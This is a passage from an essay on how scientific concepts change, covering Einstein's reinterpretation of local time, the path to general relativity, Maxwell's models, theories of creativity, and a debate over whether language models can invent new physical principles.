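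½[x/(c − v) − x/(c + v)] = vx/(c² − v²).

When v is much smaller than c, this is almost exactly vx/c², the amount that Lorentz subtracted from t. The Earth moves round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, so two clocks 3,000 kilometres apart along its path would differ by only a millionth of a second. Poincaré had worked out what local time meant in terms of clocks five years before Einstein's paper. But he treated it as an *apparent* time, which observers get by making a convenient assumption that is false in the ether.

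Einstein dropped the true time. He held that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in steady motion, and that light travels at c whatever the motion of its source. If so, the moving observers' assumption is not false, and their clocks are as right as anyone else's. He later wrote that one only had to realise that Lorentz's auxiliary quantity could be defined as time in general. According to *Convergences and Divergences* (2025), Poincaré and Einstein used much the same procedure, but for Einstein that procedure was "what time means".

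According to the formula, if two events happen at the same t but a distance x apart, their values of t′ differ by γvx/c². Lorentz treated this difference as a feature of the calculation, whereas Einstein took it to mean that two events can be simultaneous for one observer and not for another, with neither observer mistaken.

Norton illustrates this with a long platform that has a clock at each end, A on the left and B on the right. An observer standing in the middle receives a flash from each clock at the same moment. Both flashes travelled equally far at the speed of light, so the clocks must have sent them simultaneously. But for someone who sees the platform moving to the right, the observer in the middle is moving away from A's flash and towards B's. A's flash had further to go and also travelled at the speed of light, so it must have left first.

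Other effects come from the same source. To measure the length of a moving car, you have to mark the positions of its front and back at the same time, so people who disagree about what happens at the same time will disagree about the length. Lorentz also thought that moving bodies contract, but he explained it by the forces that hold matter together. His electron was a ball of charge that would fly apart unless some unknown force held it together, and he had to assume that this force changed with motion exactly as electrical forces do. The historian Michel Janssen has argued that Einstein's advantage was explaining this coincidence. In Einstein's theory, all forces change in the same way because everything exists in the same space and time.

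So Einstein's reinterpretation achieved a great deal without changing what the existing experiments should show, which is good evidence that concepts matter separately from data and equations. It is less clear that Lorentz and Poincaré missed something they ought to have seen. Norton compares their position with one that physicists accept about heat. Heat flows only from hot things to cold ones, but physicists believe that the underlying laws work equally well in both directions, even though ordinary experiments don't reveal this. One could reasonably think that the ether exists even though experiments don't reveal it either. Poincaré also regarded how clocks are set as a matter of convenience, so he had no reason to announce a discovery about time.

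Historians disagree about how abrupt the change was. Giacomini presents Einstein's paper as a powerful reformulation of problems that many physicists were already discussing. Norton thinks Einstein did not know Lorentz's 1904 paper, while Giacomini points out that a German summary of it had appeared early in 1905 in a journal held by the university library in Bern, where Einstein lived. The dispute matters more for credit than for the question here. *Voigt transformations in retrospect* (2016) reports that Einstein had read Lorentz's 1895 book, so he knew about local time either way.

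### What led Einstein there

Popular accounts of relativity often begin with an 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths. They expected the Earth's motion through the ether to shift the pattern the two beams made when they met again, but found nothing like the predicted shift. In 1949 Michelson's former colleague Robert Millikan wrote that relativity had started as a generalisation from this result.

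The evidence for that is weak. Van Dongen (2009), in *On the role of the Michelson-Morley experiment*, notes that Einstein did not explicitly mention the experiment in his 1905 paper. In 1954 Einstein said he did not remember whether he had known of it when he wrote the paper. The historian Gerald Holton concluded in 1969 that its influence was small and indirect. But Einstein had probably known of it and forgotten. In 1899 he told his fiancée, Mileva Marić, that he had read a review article, and that article described the experiment along with twelve others. In a talk at a Chicago school in 1921, he said he had wondered as a student how to detect the Earth's motion, and had then found that Michelson and others had already tried. Van Dongen trusts this account more than the later denials, because by the time Einstein made them he had come to believe that theories come mainly from mathematics.

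Even so, the experiment could not have led to relativity by itself. Norton points out that its result also fits Newton's idea that light consists of particles whose speed depends on the speed of their source. Einstein gave more weight to Hippolyte Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light in flowing water and to the slight change in the apparent direction of starlight as the Earth moves. It seems that he knew of Michelson's result and that it was one of several that made him doubt the ether.

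Norton argues that without nineteenth-century work on light, careful thought about clocks would only have confirmed Newton. He is objecting to another popular story, that Einstein simply thought harder about clocks than anyone else. Einstein started from a magnet and a loop of wire. According to the theory of the time, a magnet moving through the ether has an electric field around it and a magnet at rest does not. Yet if the wire moves along with the magnet, a second effect cancels the effect of the field and no current flows, just as if both were at rest. Einstein found it "unbearable" to treat these as two different situations. He concluded that whether there is an electric field depends on the observer's motion.

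Einstein could not make this idea work with the ordinary concept of time, so for a while he tried instead to change the theory of light so that light's speed would depend on its source. One difficulty was that a light wave would then have to carry some record of how fast its source had been moving, but light waves seemed to differ only in brightness, colour and polarisation. He questioned simultaneity only five or six weeks before he finished the paper, after a conversation with his friend Michele Besso. He credited the philosophers David Hume and Ernst Mach, who taught that a concept needs some basis in experience.

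Einstein held on to one requirement, that motion through the ether should make no difference, and tried several ways to satisfy it. The last was to change the concept of time. This history suggests that reframing can be the result of a search rather than its opposite.

### How Maxwell built a concept

Nancy Nersessian, an American philosopher and cognitive scientist, set out to explain the step Kuhn had left unclear. In *Creating Scientific Concepts* (2008), she argues that people construct new concepts gradually, by building and repairing models. Her main example is Maxwell's work on the electromagnetic field in 1861 and 1862.

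Iron filings around a magnet form curved lines. Michael Faraday had suggested that these lines of force pull lengthwise like stretched elastic and push one another apart sideways. Maxwell began by looking for something mechanical that would behave the same way, and chose a fluid full of tiny whirlpools, or vortices, each spinning round a line of force. A spinning vortex bulges outwards and shortens, which produces both the sideways push and the lengthwise pull.

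Neighbouring vortices in the model spin in the same direction, so where they touch, their surfaces move in opposite directions and would grind against each other. Engineers solve the same problem in gears by putting a small idle wheel between them, and Maxwell put a layer of small particles between the vortices. The movement of these particles from place to place could also represent an electric current, and the model now accounted for the way a changing magnetic field produces one.

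He next made the vortices elastic, to deal with static electricity. An elastic material can carry waves, and Maxwell calculated the speed of these waves from electrical measurements. It came to 193,088 miles per second, close to Fizeau's figure of 195,647 for light. Maxwell concluded that light was a wave in the same medium.

In 1865 Maxwell derived his equations again without the vortices or the particles. Nersessian explains this by what she calls generic abstraction. For example, someone who has studied a pendulum and a bouncing spring may notice what they have in common and form the general idea of an oscillator. Similarly, Maxwell kept the relations that any suitable medium would have to satisfy and dropped the specific mechanism. He still believed that some medium existed. Einstein later dropped the medium too, and the equations still held.

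Nersessian also describes other methods, including the study of limiting cases. Galileo considered how bodies of different materials fall through thick and thin substances. Their speeds differ less in thinner substances, so he reasoned that in a vacuum, which he could not produce, they would all fall at the same speed.

Her account makes the invention of a concept look much less mysterious. But it relies mostly on published papers and letters, and a paper may not present ideas in the order its author had them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem suspected that Maxwell already knew what speed he wanted and adjusted the model to get it. The case also doesn't explain why Maxwell chose vortices, or how he knew which features of the model to keep. Still, the steps look gradual, unlike the sudden flash of insight that Kuhn's comparisons with shifts in perception might suggest.

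### Degrees of conceptual change

Some new concepts are more disruptive than others. The philosopher Paul Thagard ranked nine kinds of conceptual change from mildest to most disruptive in *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992).

| Degree | Change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add an instance | That shape in the water is a whale |
| 2 | Add a minor rule | Some whales live in the Arctic |
| 3 | Add a rule that explains a lot | Whales breathe air |
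| 4 | Add a part | Whales have spleens |
| 5 | Add a relation between kinds | Dolphins are a kind of whale |
| 6 | Add a new concept | Narwhal |
| 7 | Drop a distinction | Newton no longer separated natural from forced motion |
| 8 | Move a concept to another branch | Copernicus made the Earth a planet |
| 9 | Change the basis of classification | Darwin grouped species by descent instead of likeness |

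Thagard found that scientific revolutions involve the changes near the bottom of the table. BACON's discovery of inertial mass is a sixth-degree change, because the program added a concept without changing the others. Special relativity is harder to place, because Einstein dropped the distinction between true time and local time, which is only a seventh-degree change, but speed, length, mass and energy all depend on time and had to change with it. The effect of a change evidently depends both on its kind and on how many other concepts rely on the one that changes.

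### Whether changing the space is another search

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, divided creativity along similar lines in *The Creative Mind* (1990). *Combinational* creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. *Exploratory* creativity finds new things within an accepted set of rules, which she called a conceptual space, as when a composer writes a new piece in an established style. *Transformational* creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's proposal that the carbon atoms in benzene form a ring, at a time when chemists described such molecules as open chains.

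The British computer scientist Geraint Wiggins argued in 2006 that exploring, as BACON did, differs less deeply than it appears to from transforming, as Einstein seems to have done. He described a creative system by three sets of rules. R determines which ideas are acceptable, T determines how the system moves from one idea to the next, and E determines how valuable an idea is. The universe, U, contains every possible idea, most of which R excludes. A system explores by using T to move through the acceptable ideas, looking for ones that score highly under E.

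Transforming the space means changing R or T. Wiggins observed that these rules can themselves be written down, so a second system, with its own R, T and E, can search through possible sets of rules. Transforming the original space is then the same as exploring this space of rule sets. For physicists in 1900, R included the rule that there is one true time. Einstein's discovery was a move in the space of rule sets, from a set that included this rule to one that did not.

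Wiggins also described what might prompt such a move. T sometimes leads to an idea outside those R allows that still scores highly under E, which is a reason to reconsider R. Local time fits this description quite well, since it broke the accepted rules for time and kept giving the right answers.

Yamaguchi and Sugio (2025), in *Computationally Reframing the Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, treat a scientist's theory as a constraint on which hypotheses the scientist will consider at all. They reject the idea that it is just a set of starting probabilities for various hypotheses. The difference matters because evidence can raise the probability of an unlikely hypothesis only if someone has included it among those being considered.

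Formally, then, Simon was right that reframing can be a kind of search, but the search is still difficult in practice. A search through sets of rules needs a list of rules to change, and people do not know all the rules they follow. Few physicists before 1905 would have listed absolute simultaneity among their assumptions. Judging a set of rules is also slow, because someone has to explore the space it defines before they can say whether it contains anything good. Einstein spent a long time on the idea that light's speed depends on its source, without success. Finally, the universe U contains every possible idea by definition, but a real program can reach only the ones its language can express.

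### Whether language models can reframe

Some recent authors think that LLMs can explore and combine but not transform. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, describes them as interpolation machines that recombine what they learned in training. He argues that special relativity required physicists to abandon concepts they already had, and that no recombination would have produced it. A fair test would be to give a system everything known up to 1905 and see whether it finds the theory. He calls the question open, though he doubts the evidence so far justifies much confidence.

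Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, makes a similar argument about data. In the 1840s and 1850s, most English doctors blamed cholera on bad air, and the statistician William Farr found that cholera deaths in London fell steadily with height above the Thames. He thought this was because foul air collected in low places, but the low-lying districts were also closer to contaminated river water, which was the real cause. Djajadikerta argues that an AI system trained on Farr's records might have predicted the next outbreak very well without arriving at the idea of a germ in the water. He warns of "hypernormal science", in which predictions keep improving and nobody asks a new kind of question.

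The rest of the cholera story partly supports him. In 1854 the physician John Snow took the official records of deaths and found out which company supplied water to each house. Deaths were more than eight times as common in houses supplied by a company that drew its water from a dirty stretch of the Thames as in houses supplied by another company. Snow needed a new column of data, and he collected it because he already suspected the water. A program confined to Farr's table could not have done that, but many current AI systems can propose hypotheses and request more data.

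A more basic objection to Jeannot's contrast between recombining and abandoning is that recombining ideas can lead someone to abandon one, as it did with Einstein. The ideas he used were all available. Physicists had known since Newton's time that mechanics works the same way in steady motion, and Poincaré had extended this principle to the whole of physics in 1904. The constant speed of light came from Maxwell, and the distrust of concepts without a basis in experience came from Hume and Mach. Einstein combined these ideas and found that they contradicted each other unless he gave up absolute simultaneity. Thagard later examined 100 scientific discoveries and 100 inventions, and reported that all of them could be understood as combinations of earlier ideas. If that is right, only recombining ideas does not distinguish LLMs from people. It may also mean that "combination" is too broad a term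 to settle the question.

LLMs also don't seem to lack the means to express a new framework. A model that can write any sentence can write that local time is simply time. Its problem is more likely to be with reaching such a sentence (Wiggins's T) and recognising that it is worth pursuing (his E). There is some evidence on the first. Jeannot himself reports that in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane, using methods from algebraic number theory that nobody had thought to apply. This was an impressive combination of distant fields, but it answered a question that mathematicians had already posed in terms they already used.

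Recognising a good framework may be harder. Djajadikerta points out that automated research systems have to score their own ideas, usually by how well they agree with existing science or would fare in peer review. A real reframing would probably score low. Experiments would not have helped at first to choose between Lorentz's theory and Einstein's, since both accounted for the known results about equally well. A score that penalised assumptions might have favoured Einstein, who did not need a separate one about the unknown force inside the electron. But simplicity can mislead, as it did with the Titius–Bode rule. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, a ball of positive charge with electrons scattered through it, was also simple and soon proved wrong.

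## The argument from general relativity that language models cannot invent principles

In 1905 Einstein gave a new meaning to equations that Lorentz and Poincaré already had. When he began work on general relativity two years later, there were no existing equations to reinterpret. He started from the principle that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, and needed eight years to find a theory that fit it. Zahavy, a DeepMind researcher, uses this history to argue that LLMs cannot invent such principles. His argument depends on details that historians have reconstructed from Einstein's papers, his letters and a surviving notebook.

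### The falling observer

In 1907 the physicist Johannes Stark asked Einstein for a review article on relativity. Most of physics needed little change to fit the 1905 theory, but gravity was a problem. In Newton's theory the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly, which makes sense only if "now" means the same thing in both places. Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone* that this looked easy to fix. Physicists could let gravity travel at the speed of light, so that the Earth would respond to a movement of the Sun after about eight minutes. There were many ways to do this, all of which changed Newton's predictions only slightly. Poincaré and the mathematician Hermann Minkowski saw no serious difficulty.

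Einstein noticed that in the simplest of these repaired theories, a body moving sideways falls a little more slowly than one dropped from rest. The difference was far too small to measure, and other physicists who knew about it ignored it. But it contradicted Galileo's finding that all bodies fall alike, which Einstein believed was exactly true. Newton's theory gives no reason for that finding. It contains two quantities called mass. Inertial mass is a body's resistance to being accelerated, and gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it, so

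acceleration in free fall = (gravitational mass ÷ inertial mass) × strength of the field.

All bodies fall alike because the two masses are always equal. In Newton's theory this is a coincidence.

While he was thinking about this, Einstein had what he later called "the happiest thought of my life": someone falling freely from a roof does not feel their own weight. He then considered the reverse case, in which a physicist wakes up in a closed box, far from any star, while something pulls the box upwards faster and faster. Anything the physicist lets go of is left behind, so it seems to fall to the floor, at the same rate whatever it is made of. Einstein's *principle of equivalence* holds that the physicist is in a real gravitational field, and that no experiment inside the box would show otherwise. Norton stresses how much this added to what physicists already knew, which was that bodies would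 fall in the same way in the accelerating box and in a gravitational field. Einstein asserted that every other process would match too, including the behaviour of light and clocks.

The principle led to predictions at once. If a lamp on the floor of the box shines at the ceiling, a height h above it, while the box accelerates at a rate g, the light takes about h/c to arrive. By then the ceiling is moving gh/c faster than the lamp was when the light left, so the waves arrive stretched by a fraction gh/c². If the principle is right, the same thing happens in a building on Earth, and a clock on the ground floor runs slower than one upstairs by about one part in 10¹⁶ for each metre between them. Light crossing the box also follows a curved path to the physicist, so gravity must bend light. In 1911 Einstein realised that astronomers could check this by photographing stars that appear close to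 the Sun during a solar eclipse.

By 1912 Einstein had a theory of gravitational fields that do not change with time. Another thought experiment then suggested how to go further. About 31 one-foot rulers fit round the edge of a stationary disc ten feet across. If a disc of that size is spinning, the rulers along its edge contract because they lie in the direction of motion, while the rulers across it do not. More than 31 therefore fit round the edge but still only ten fit across, so the circumference is more than π times the diameter. Acceleration could evidently produce both gravity and a geometry different from Euclid's, which suggested that gravity was connected to geometry.

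### The equations that Einstein dropped

Einstein did not know the mathematics of curved spaces, so in the summer of 1912 he asked Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician and former classmate, for help. Grossmann found a method for writing equations that hold in any coordinate system. Coordinates are only labels, like the grid on a map, so a law of nature should not depend on which ones are used. The new equations also had to have the right *Newtonian limit*, meaning that they had to give almost the same answers as Newton's theory where gravity is weak and steady and things move much more slowly than light. This was necessary because Newton's theory works extremely well in the solar system.

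Einstein came very close in his notebook from this period. On one page, reproduced by the historians Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn in Physics Today (2015), he wrote down the core of the equations he would publish on 4 November 1915 and labelled it "probable gravitation tensor". But he gave it up, and in June 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, which were wrong and held only in certain coordinates. Their paper is usually known as *Entwurf* ("outline"), the first word of its German title.

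Historians disagree about the reason. To compare a very general equation with Newton's, you first have to pick convenient coordinates, and Einstein's biographer Abraham Pais thought that Einstein did not yet understand this. Norton, who published the first analysis of the notebook, found that Einstein had picked suitable coordinates on that page, and suggested that the trouble was rotation instead. Einstein wanted to treat the outward push that people feel on a roundabout as a kind of gravity, but the description of a rotating observer did not fit his coordinates. Janssen and Renn explain why that would have bothered him, and their account makes Pais partly right. Physicists today use whatever coordinates suit the problem, but Einstein made his choice part of the theory, so the same coordinates had to work for everything.

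Norton also points to a mistake about physics. Einstein expected the space around the Sun to be flat, but the correct equations make it slightly curved. In later accounts, which Norton (2005) examined in *What Was Einstein's "Fateful Prejudice"?*, Einstein blamed a prejudice. He had represented the gravitational field by a single mathematical term where Grossmann's methods suggested a sum of three.

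An eclipse in August 1914 nearly exposed the error. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich went to the Crimea to photograph it, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him. A good photograph would have shown starlight bending by twice as much as Einstein's theory then predicted.

### November 1915

The Entwurf theory fell apart during 1915. It did not explain Mercury's orbit. In September Einstein found that it did not treat rotation as he wanted, and in October that his proof that no other equations would do was mistaken. He also knew that David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of the time, was working on the same problem. On 4 November he published the equations he had dropped three years earlier. He modified them on 11 November, showed on 18 November that they accounted for Mercury's orbit, and published the final version on 25 November. In modern notation it is

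Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = (8πG/c⁴)Tᵢₖ.

The left side describes the geometry of spacetime. The metric, gᵢₖ, converts differences in coordinates into actual lengths and times, while Rᵢₖ and R, which physicists calculate from the metric, measure curvature. The right side describes what is in spacetime. T gives the density and flow of energy and momentum, including pressure, and G is Newton's gravitational constant. The letters i and k each stand for one of the four dimensions, and the line is shorthand for ten equations. The factor 8πG/c⁴ is so small in everyday units that even the Sun curves spacetime only slightly, which is why Newton's theory works so well.

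It is also unclear how Einstein returned to the equations in his notebook. In later life he insisted that mathematics alone could have led him to them, which Janssen and Renn call "highly misleading" as a description of what he did. They think he kept most of the machinery of the Entwurf theory and changed its definition of the gravitational field, which gave him the notebook equations. If so, the wrong theory served as scaffolding for the right one. Alternatively, he may have returned to the mathematics of curvature first and reworked the physics afterwards. Janssen and Renn admit that no document settles the matter, but they emphasise that he needed both the mathematics, which made the equations hold in enough coordinate systems, and the physics, which ensured that energy was conserved.

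### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy published *LLMs can't jump* in January 2026, and a leading AI conference, the International Conference on Machine Learning, accepted it as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. The "jump" comes from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A line leaps from sense experience up to the axioms of a theory, and logic then leads down from the axioms to consequences that people can test. Zahavy's argument has roughly five steps:

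1. Newton's theory was so accurate that it left almost no error signal, a measured gap between prediction and observation that could tell a learner to change. Einstein therefore could not have found general relativity by looking for patterns in data.
2. He could not have deduced its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms.
3. He reached the equivalence principle by abduction, and did so by imagining a physical experience, that of an observer who is falling or shut in an accelerating box.
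4. LLMs manipulate the language of physics without any access to the experiences that give it meaning.
5. They are therefore "structurally incapable" of the jump, and machines that can make it will need interactive *world models*.

A world model is a program that predicts how an environment will change. Zahavy thinks video generators such as Google's Veo are not enough, since they show an apple falling only because apples usually fall in their training videos. He prefers systems like Google's Genie, in which a user or program can act and see what happens. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a machine would have to be able to cut the lift cable itself.

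Zahavy concedes that a modern LLM could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions, and that current systems could in principle find and remove an error like the one from 1913. He claims only that an LLM could not have come up with the assumptions.

### Whether there was an error signal

Newton's theory did fail in one case. Mercury's orbit turned by 43 arcseconds per century more than astronomers could explain, or one degree in a little over 8,000 years. Zahavy says astronomers blamed an undiscovered planet, Vulcan, and that nobody considered the anomaly important enough to threaten Newton's theory. Einstein was more interested in it than this suggests. In December 1907 he told his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped to explain it with a relativistic theory of gravity. In 1913 he and Besso tested the Entwurf equations on it, in calculations that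 Janssen and Renn reproduce in *How Einstein Found His Field Equations*. They got only 18 arcseconds, while the final theory gave 43.

Mercury therefore provided an error signal that Einstein used to check his theories, but it did not show him what to change, so Zahavy's point survives in a weaker form. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that the anomaly would disappear if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. A program that adjusted Newton's theory a little at a time to reduce its errors would probably have found something like Hall's formula long before it found curved spacetime. Studies of the Moon's motion soon ruled out Hall's idea, but the program could have made another small adjustment just as easily.

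The theoretical conflict between Newton's gravity and special relativity was a stronger signal, and every physicist who accepted relativity could see it. Zahavy accepts that an AI system could spot this contradiction, but he thinks the signal was weak because nobody had to replace Newton's theory. Several physicists found the signal strong enough to attempt a new theory of gravity. In 1912 the German physicist Max Abraham published one in which the speed of light varies with gravity, an idea he took from Einstein. He soon rejected relativity itself. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström instead proposed a theory in which the speed of light stays constant and gravity changes a body's mass.

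Nordström's second version, from 1913, made inertial and gravitational mass equal, and Einstein considered it the main competitor to his own theory. In 1914 Einstein and Adriaan Fokker showed that it too could be written as a theory of curved spacetime, with one equation instead of ten. But in Nordström's theory gravity does not bend light, and Mercury's orbit turns slightly in the wrong direction. Physicists could therefore use observations to choose between the two theories, even though observations could not have led them to either one.

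These rivals both help and hurt Zahavy's case. They show that a physicist could reach a serious theory of gravity, even one that turned out to describe curved spacetime, by trying to remove a contradiction. But Nordström worked from the same contradiction and did not find general relativity. Einstein went further by demanding that gravity and acceleration match in every respect. He did so partly because of an effect that was too small to measure, which others knew about but thought unimportant.

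### Whether the axioms could have been deduced

By definition, nobody can deduce a theory's axioms within that theory, but an axiom of one theory may follow from another. Zahavy lists seven assumptions from which Einstein worked, and he says Einstein *deduced* one of them, that gravitational energy is itself a source of gravity. It followed from E = mc² and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass. Another assumption replaces the terms in Newton's equation with their counterparts in curved spacetime, which is closer to analogy than to a leap from experience. Zahavy also calls the idea of building a field theory of gravity on the model of Maxwell's equations "fundamentally a deduction". The equivalence principle is the only assumption for which he describes an act of imagined experience.

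That principle was not enough to produce the theory. In an essay on how Einstein worked, Norton argues that Einstein's principles could not by themselves have led him to the final equations, and that his simple story of being guided by them leaves out most of his false steps. One principle was that all motion, including acceleration, is relative. Einstein hoped his theory would achieve this, but Norton reports growing agreement that general relativity does not do so in any interesting sense. The principles were more like hints than axioms. They helped Einstein choose what to try next even though some were mistaken, so a machine would not need to get them exactly right either.

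One published reply, which *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) attributes to Zheng-Xin, is that work by the physicist Richard Feynman gives another way to reach the equations. Feynman started from special relativity and quantum theory and assumed that a massless particle, the graviton, carries gravity. The graviton must have spin 2, partly because a force carried by spin-1 particles makes like charges repel, while masses attract. Working out how such particles can interact consistently leads to Einstein's equations, and the equality of inertial and gravitational mass follows. This route is more deductive and doesn't need Einstein's thought experiments about lifts and falling observers. But physicists developed it decades after 1915, using quantum ideas that Einstein did not have and knowing what answer to expect, so it is unclear whether anyone would have followed it without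 Einstein's theory to aim at.

### Whether imagined experience was necessary

Einstein probably did think in roughly the way Zahavy describes. In 1945 he told the mathematician Jacques Hadamard that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, and that its elements were visual and sometimes muscular. But his memory of how he found his principle may be unreliable, since he misremembered how he found his equations. Norton's account also gives calculation a larger part, since Einstein thought of the falling observer while he was worrying about a result in other people's theories. Einstein had never spent time in free fall or in an accelerating box in space, but he could work out what would happen there from the textbook laws of motion.

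A more serious problem is that Einstein could not have learned from a simulation that his principle was true. Suppose a programmer in 1907 had built a perfect simulator of the physics of the day, in which gravity pulls on matter but has no effect on light. A beam of light would curve in the accelerating box but go straight in a box standing on a planet. Anyone who ran both experiments would have concluded that gravity and acceleration are not equivalent. Einstein's contribution was to insist that they must be, and to change the physics accordingly. A world model trained on ordinary video would have the same limitation, because gravity near the Earth bends light far too little for a camera to record. Zahavy partly acknowledges this when he adds that future systems may also need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured. These beliefs may matter more than the simulation.

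Several replies accept that ideas need some connection to the world but deny that the thinker needs a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, January 2026) argues that an agent in an entirely digital environment could have that connection. Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that a good diagram or notation can play the role that Zahavy gives to the senses. Farmer concentrates on what he calls identity abduction, the guess that two things from different fields are really the same. He describes an AI model that looked at a figure from a theory of gravitational waves, proposed that its central mathematics matched a method astronomers use to map dark matter, and then checked the match. Farmer says that one such episode can refute only the claim that models can never do this, and he has proposed a set of tests to find out how common it is.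 The equivalence principle resembles his examples because it identifies two familiar things with each other.

Balani and Panda offer a different counterexample, Max Planck's proposal in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation in units of E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h a new constant. They say that classical physics predicted an infinite amount of radiation from any hot object, and that Planck had to avoid this result. According to historians, the infinity did not worry Planck, and it was not called the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911. He was trying to save an earlier formula that new measurements of infrared radiation had contradicted. He guessed a formula that fitted the measurements, then spent about two months looking for a way to derive it, and the only way he found was to divide energy into units. Planck therefore had a clear error signal, which makes him a bad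 example of a theorist without data. But he also invented a fundamental principle without imagining what anything felt like, which is enough to count against the need for a body.

Balani and Panda also argue that LLMs are limited because they face no physical penalty for being wrong. Planck does not seem to have faced one either, since believing a wrong formula takes no more energy than believing a right one.

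### Whether language models lack what Einstein used

Tests of abduction in LLMs give mixed results. *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on simple logical problems and found that they generally did worse at abduction than at deduction. This fits Zahavy's view that LLMs are weaker at abduction, but it doesn't show that they are incapable of it.

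Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026), in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, tried to test part of the jump directly. They gave models incomplete mathematical structures that have an obvious completion, then added a rule that excludes it. In the simplest case, a path leads from one item, through a hidden set, to another item. The obvious guess is that the hidden set also has one item. The added rule requires an operation on the hidden set that changes something when performed once, restores everything when performed twice, and never disturbs the path. The set may have at most three items. The only solution is a set of exactly three, with one item on the path and two that swap places.

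On one group of these puzzles, three leading models gave the obvious answer in 106 of 108 trials without the rule. With the rule, they gave the correct new answer in 159 of 162 trials. So they can drop a natural assumption and invent a replacement. But they had been told which rule to satisfy and what form the answer should take, while Einstein had to work out for himself that gravity must match acceleration exactly. Shi and colleagues say that their experiment doesn't test whether models can propose such constraints.

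Zahavy may not disagree with results like these. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he accepts that LLMs can manage selective abduction, such as a doctor's diagnosis, but denies that they can manage "manipulative" abduction, in which someone invents a cause that language has no template for. This claim is narrower and more plausible, but the equivalence principle is an odd example, since Einstein stated it in a 1907 review article using words that any physicist already knew.

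Some of Zahavy's evidence is also out of date. He asks how models that struggle to work out the rules of basic arithmetic could invent new physics, and cites two studies from 2024. This was already hard to reconcile with the gold-medal results in the International Mathematical Olympiad that he mentions on the next page, and AI systems have since settled famous open problems. He says that LLMs fail at spatial tasks that are trivial for toddlers, but gives no figures. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and can write and run physics simulations, so they are no longer confined to "the logical deduction of existing texts".

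Even if all of Zahavy's premises were true, it would not follow that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of finding such a principle. At most, the premises show that Einstein used imagined experience and that LLMs do not have it. Zahavy would also need to show that there is no other way to find such a principle, and the cases of Planck and Feynman make that unlikely. He limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that in mathematics "the abstract landscape of formal systems" would take the place of the physical world. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) follows up this suggestion with four ways mathematicians arrive at new rules, and leaves open whether all of them count as abduction. If a machine could make the jump in mathematics without a body, it might also be able to make it in physics by starting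 from the mathematics, as Feynman did.

So far no AI system has invented a principle of this importance in physics. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI finding solutions and equations, including Cranmer's dark matter formula, but put only a question mark for frameworks, the category in which they place general relativity. They do not conclude that machines cannot invent one. They think the most prominent systems predict without explaining mainly because people have chosen to build and reward systems for accurate prediction.

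## The view that choosing the problem is the hard part

Shalyt and colleagues write that AI systems can easily produce new ideas with a large enough search, and that it is harder to estimate how valuable each idea will prove. Scientists call the ability to estimate this *research taste*. It includes *problem selection*, which is deciding which question deserves work and for how long, as well as judging which approach to a question will be fruitful. If taste is what most people lack, a machine that generates thousands of hypotheses has automated only the easier part of the work.

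### Poincaré, Polanyi and Hamming

In a 1908 lecture on mathematical invention, Poincaré argued that anyone can combine known mathematical facts in new ways, but that nearly all the combinations are worthless, and inventing means picking out the few useful ones. He recalled putting aside his work on a type of function to go on a geological excursion. As he stepped onto a bus, he realised that the transformations he had been using were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. To explain such moments, he supposed that an unconscious part of the mind tries out huge numbers of combinations and that a feeling for mathematical beauty filters out all but the promising ones, so mathematicians don't have to inspect every candidate. The feeling can mislead, since when one of his sudden ideas turned out to be false, it was usually one that would have been elegant if true.

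In Wiggins's terms, Poincaré thought the hard part was E, the rule for valuing ideas, and the easy part was T, the rule for generating them. His only evidence is introspection, and he could not observe the combinations that never reached his awareness.

The Hungarian-born chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that taste comes in even earlier, when someone first notices a problem. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he discussed a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can search for anything, since you already have what you know and would not recognise what you don't know. Yet scientists do search, and sometimes succeed, which Polanyi explained by saying that people know more than they can tell. A good scientist senses that some scattered facts belong together before being able to say how, and this sense grows stronger as the solution gets closer.

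Simon replied in 1976 that a searcher needs only a test for the solution. Anyone can look for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, for example, because any particular even number is easy to check. This removes the paradox for problems that come with a test. It helps less with a problem like Darwin's, where nobody could say beforehand what a solution would look like, and it gives no way to choose a problem. Polanyi's account has a different weakness, because a sense of hidden order can be strong and still be wrong. Kepler had that sense about his nested regular solids, and he never gave the idea up.

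Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, gave more practical advice in his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*. Over lunch with the chemists, he asked what the important problems in their field were. A week or so later he asked which of them they were working on. Eventually he asked why they were working on anything else, and he was no longer welcome at their table. Hamming considered a problem important only if someone had a reasonable line of attack on it. He therefore excluded antigravity and time travel, which would change the world but which nobody knows how to begin working on.

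### A rough formula

Hamming's advice combines three estimates, which one can write as

value of a project = (chance of success × payoff) ÷ effort.

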